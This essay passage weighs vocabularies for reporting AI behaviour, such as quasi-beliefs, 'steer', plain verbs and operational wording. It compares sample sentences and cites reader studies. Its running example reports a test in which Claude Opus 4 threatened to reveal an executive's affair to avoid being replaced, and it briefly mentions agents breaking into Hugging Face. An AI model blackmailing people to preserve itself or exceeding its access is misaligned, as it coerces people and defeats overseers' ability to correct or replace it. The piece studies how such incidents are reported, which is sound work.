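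Congdon's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model's quasi-beliefs can reverse at once if a user tells it to play a villain, so they may reflect the situation more than the model. The blackmail results partly support this, since a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate by more than half. A writer who says a model "acted as if" it believed something therefore needs to state the conditions under which it did so.

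Congdon suggests replacing "believe" and "desire" with "predict" and "steer", terms borrowed from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "Claude steered towards staying in use" means that the model's actions tended towards an outcome, without implying that it wanted anything. But "steered" leaves out the method, so the report would still have to mention the threat.

LaCroix and colleagues would probably not accept any of these markers. They argue that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes do not remove the risk of misleading the public when a word has a strong everyday meaning. One of their examples is a paper on language models that uses words such as "thought" and "deception", with a footnote saying that these imply no human-like mechanism. Few people who hear about the paper will see the footnote. "Quasi-" is attached to the word itself, so readers will see it unless an editor cuts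 it to save space.

"As if" can also imply too much. "He acted as if he cared" usually means that he didn't. Someone who reads that a model acted as if it wanted to avoid replacement may conclude that it was pretending and would have given up easily. Chalmers's prefix is meant to leave open whether the model really wanted to avoid it.

### Plain verbs with the circumstances attached

The remaining option is to let the software be the doer, choose a verb for what it did, and put the circumstances in the same sentence:

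In a test set at a fictional company, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened in 86 of 100 runs to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the model's replacement, although nobody had told it to threaten anyone.

"Threatened" is a borderline case between words for actions and words for minds. But people also say that a letter threatens legal action, and they are describing its contents. The verbs in most reports about agents, such as "emailed", "deleted" and "installed", are easier to defend.

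Bender and Inie would object that the sentence presents the model as the actor, which in their view obscures the people who built it. Putting the company's name at the start of the sentence partly answers this, because readers learn who made the model before they learn what it did. They still do not learn whose choices made the threat possible. The operational version is better in this respect because it includes the fact that Anthropic let the model send email without approval.

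Whatever vocabulary reporters use, they must also judge which circumstances to mention. Anthropic's researchers wrote the emails so that milder ways of avoiding replacement looked hopeless. That may matter as much as the fact that nobody told the model to make a threat, but two sentences have little room for both. The result will seem forced if a reporter mentions only the closed-off options, and spontaneous if the reporter mentions only the missing instruction.

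Headlines have less room still, though enough for the essentials. "In test, Anthropic's AI threatened to expose affair" is eight words long.

### The versions side by side

The table compares the blackmail reports. Its entries on what readers would expect and whom they would hold responsible are guesses based on the wording, since nobody has tested these sentences on readers.

| Wording | Words | Who appears responsible | What readers might expect next | What is lost |
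|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("blackmailed") | 30 | The model | More blackmail | What the threat was |
| Replacement | 42 | Anthropic's researchers | Threats when researchers seek them | That nobody asked for a threat |
| Operational | 41 | Anthropic | Threats from unsupervised email agents | That the model sent the threat |
| Technical | 27 | Unclear | Some kind of fault | What the model did |
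| Marked mental word | 38 | The model | Other attempts to avoid replacement | Doubt about the motive |
| Plain verb | 41 | The model and its maker | Threats that nobody requested | That the model could send email unsupervised |

Length is a weak argument against any of these vocabularies. The longest version has 12 more words than the ordinary one, mostly because it describes the threat. How long readers take to understand the words matters more, which counts against "conversation simulator" and "agentic misalignment".

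The best short report would probably combine two vocabularies, one for what the company did and one for what the software did. For example, the sentence "Anthropic let its model send email without approval in a test at an invented company" could come before the plain sentence about the threat.

### Whether substitutes inform readers better

There appears to be no published evidence that any of these substitutes helps readers understand an AI system or an incident better than ordinary wording does. The closest experiments measured opinions or used comprehension questions for another purpose.

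Hou and colleagues tested something close to what Brookings recommends. Their human-like articles described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that influence what people buy, while the plain articles described companies using "complex sets of algorithms" to do so. The evidence favoured no effect of this wording on how much responsibility readers assigned to developers or to the AI. If the critics are right, the plain articles should have made readers hold developers more responsible, because they present the companies as the ones acting.

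The experiment's reading test provides no evidence that plain wording is easier to understand. Slightly more people failed it after reading a packet with plain wording than after reading one with human-like wording, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used the test only to exclude careless readers.

Changing a system's name can change what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", and asked what they thought it was like. In a second experiment, 622 people read a description in which either a human manager or a system with one of six names gave a factory worker a maintenance job or judged a call-centre employee's performance. The name affected how complex people thought the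 systems were and how much they trusted them.

This seems to conflict with Inie and colleagues' finding that human-like sales pitches did not make products more popular overall. The results may differ because participants in Langer and colleagues' first experiment were given only the term, while the sales pitches described what each product did. If so, the choice of name will matter most to people who see only a headline.

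A name can change opinions without making them more accurate. One reason Bender and Inie give for avoiding "artificial intelligence" is research in which people associated the term with greater competence than "machine learning" or "decision support system". But systems vary in competence, and a term that led people to expect little would have prepared them badly for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

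Bender and Inie also hope that better wording will teach people how AI works. They cite a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and more likely to see it as magical. That finding does not show that people learn more about AI when they read "probabilistic automation" instead of "AI".

### What the proposals agree on

The sharpest disagreement is over whether software may be the subject of a sentence, though the positions are closer than they appear. Bender and Inie want writers to attribute agency to people, but their own list includes "the model reflects bias". Brookings, which is equally concerned about accountability, accepts sentences in which systems detect, classify and rank.

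None of the proposals requires a word for feelings. Chalmers's quasi-desires concern only behaviour, and a plain verb such as "emailed" implies nothing about experience. Bender and Inie, Brookings and the AP also agree that writers should specify which system or company they mean instead of writing "AI" as if it were a single thing.

The proposals also largely agree that writers should state the circumstances. Bender and Inie advise writers to specify what goes into a system and what comes out. Brookings says specifications should state the conditions a system has to work under, and Congdon's point about villains shows why anyone who writes "acted as if" has to state them too. In the blackmail test, the input was a set of invented emails. None of the four headlines from May 2025 mentioned a test, so all four would have needed rewriting under any of these proposals, including those that would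 have allowed "threatened".
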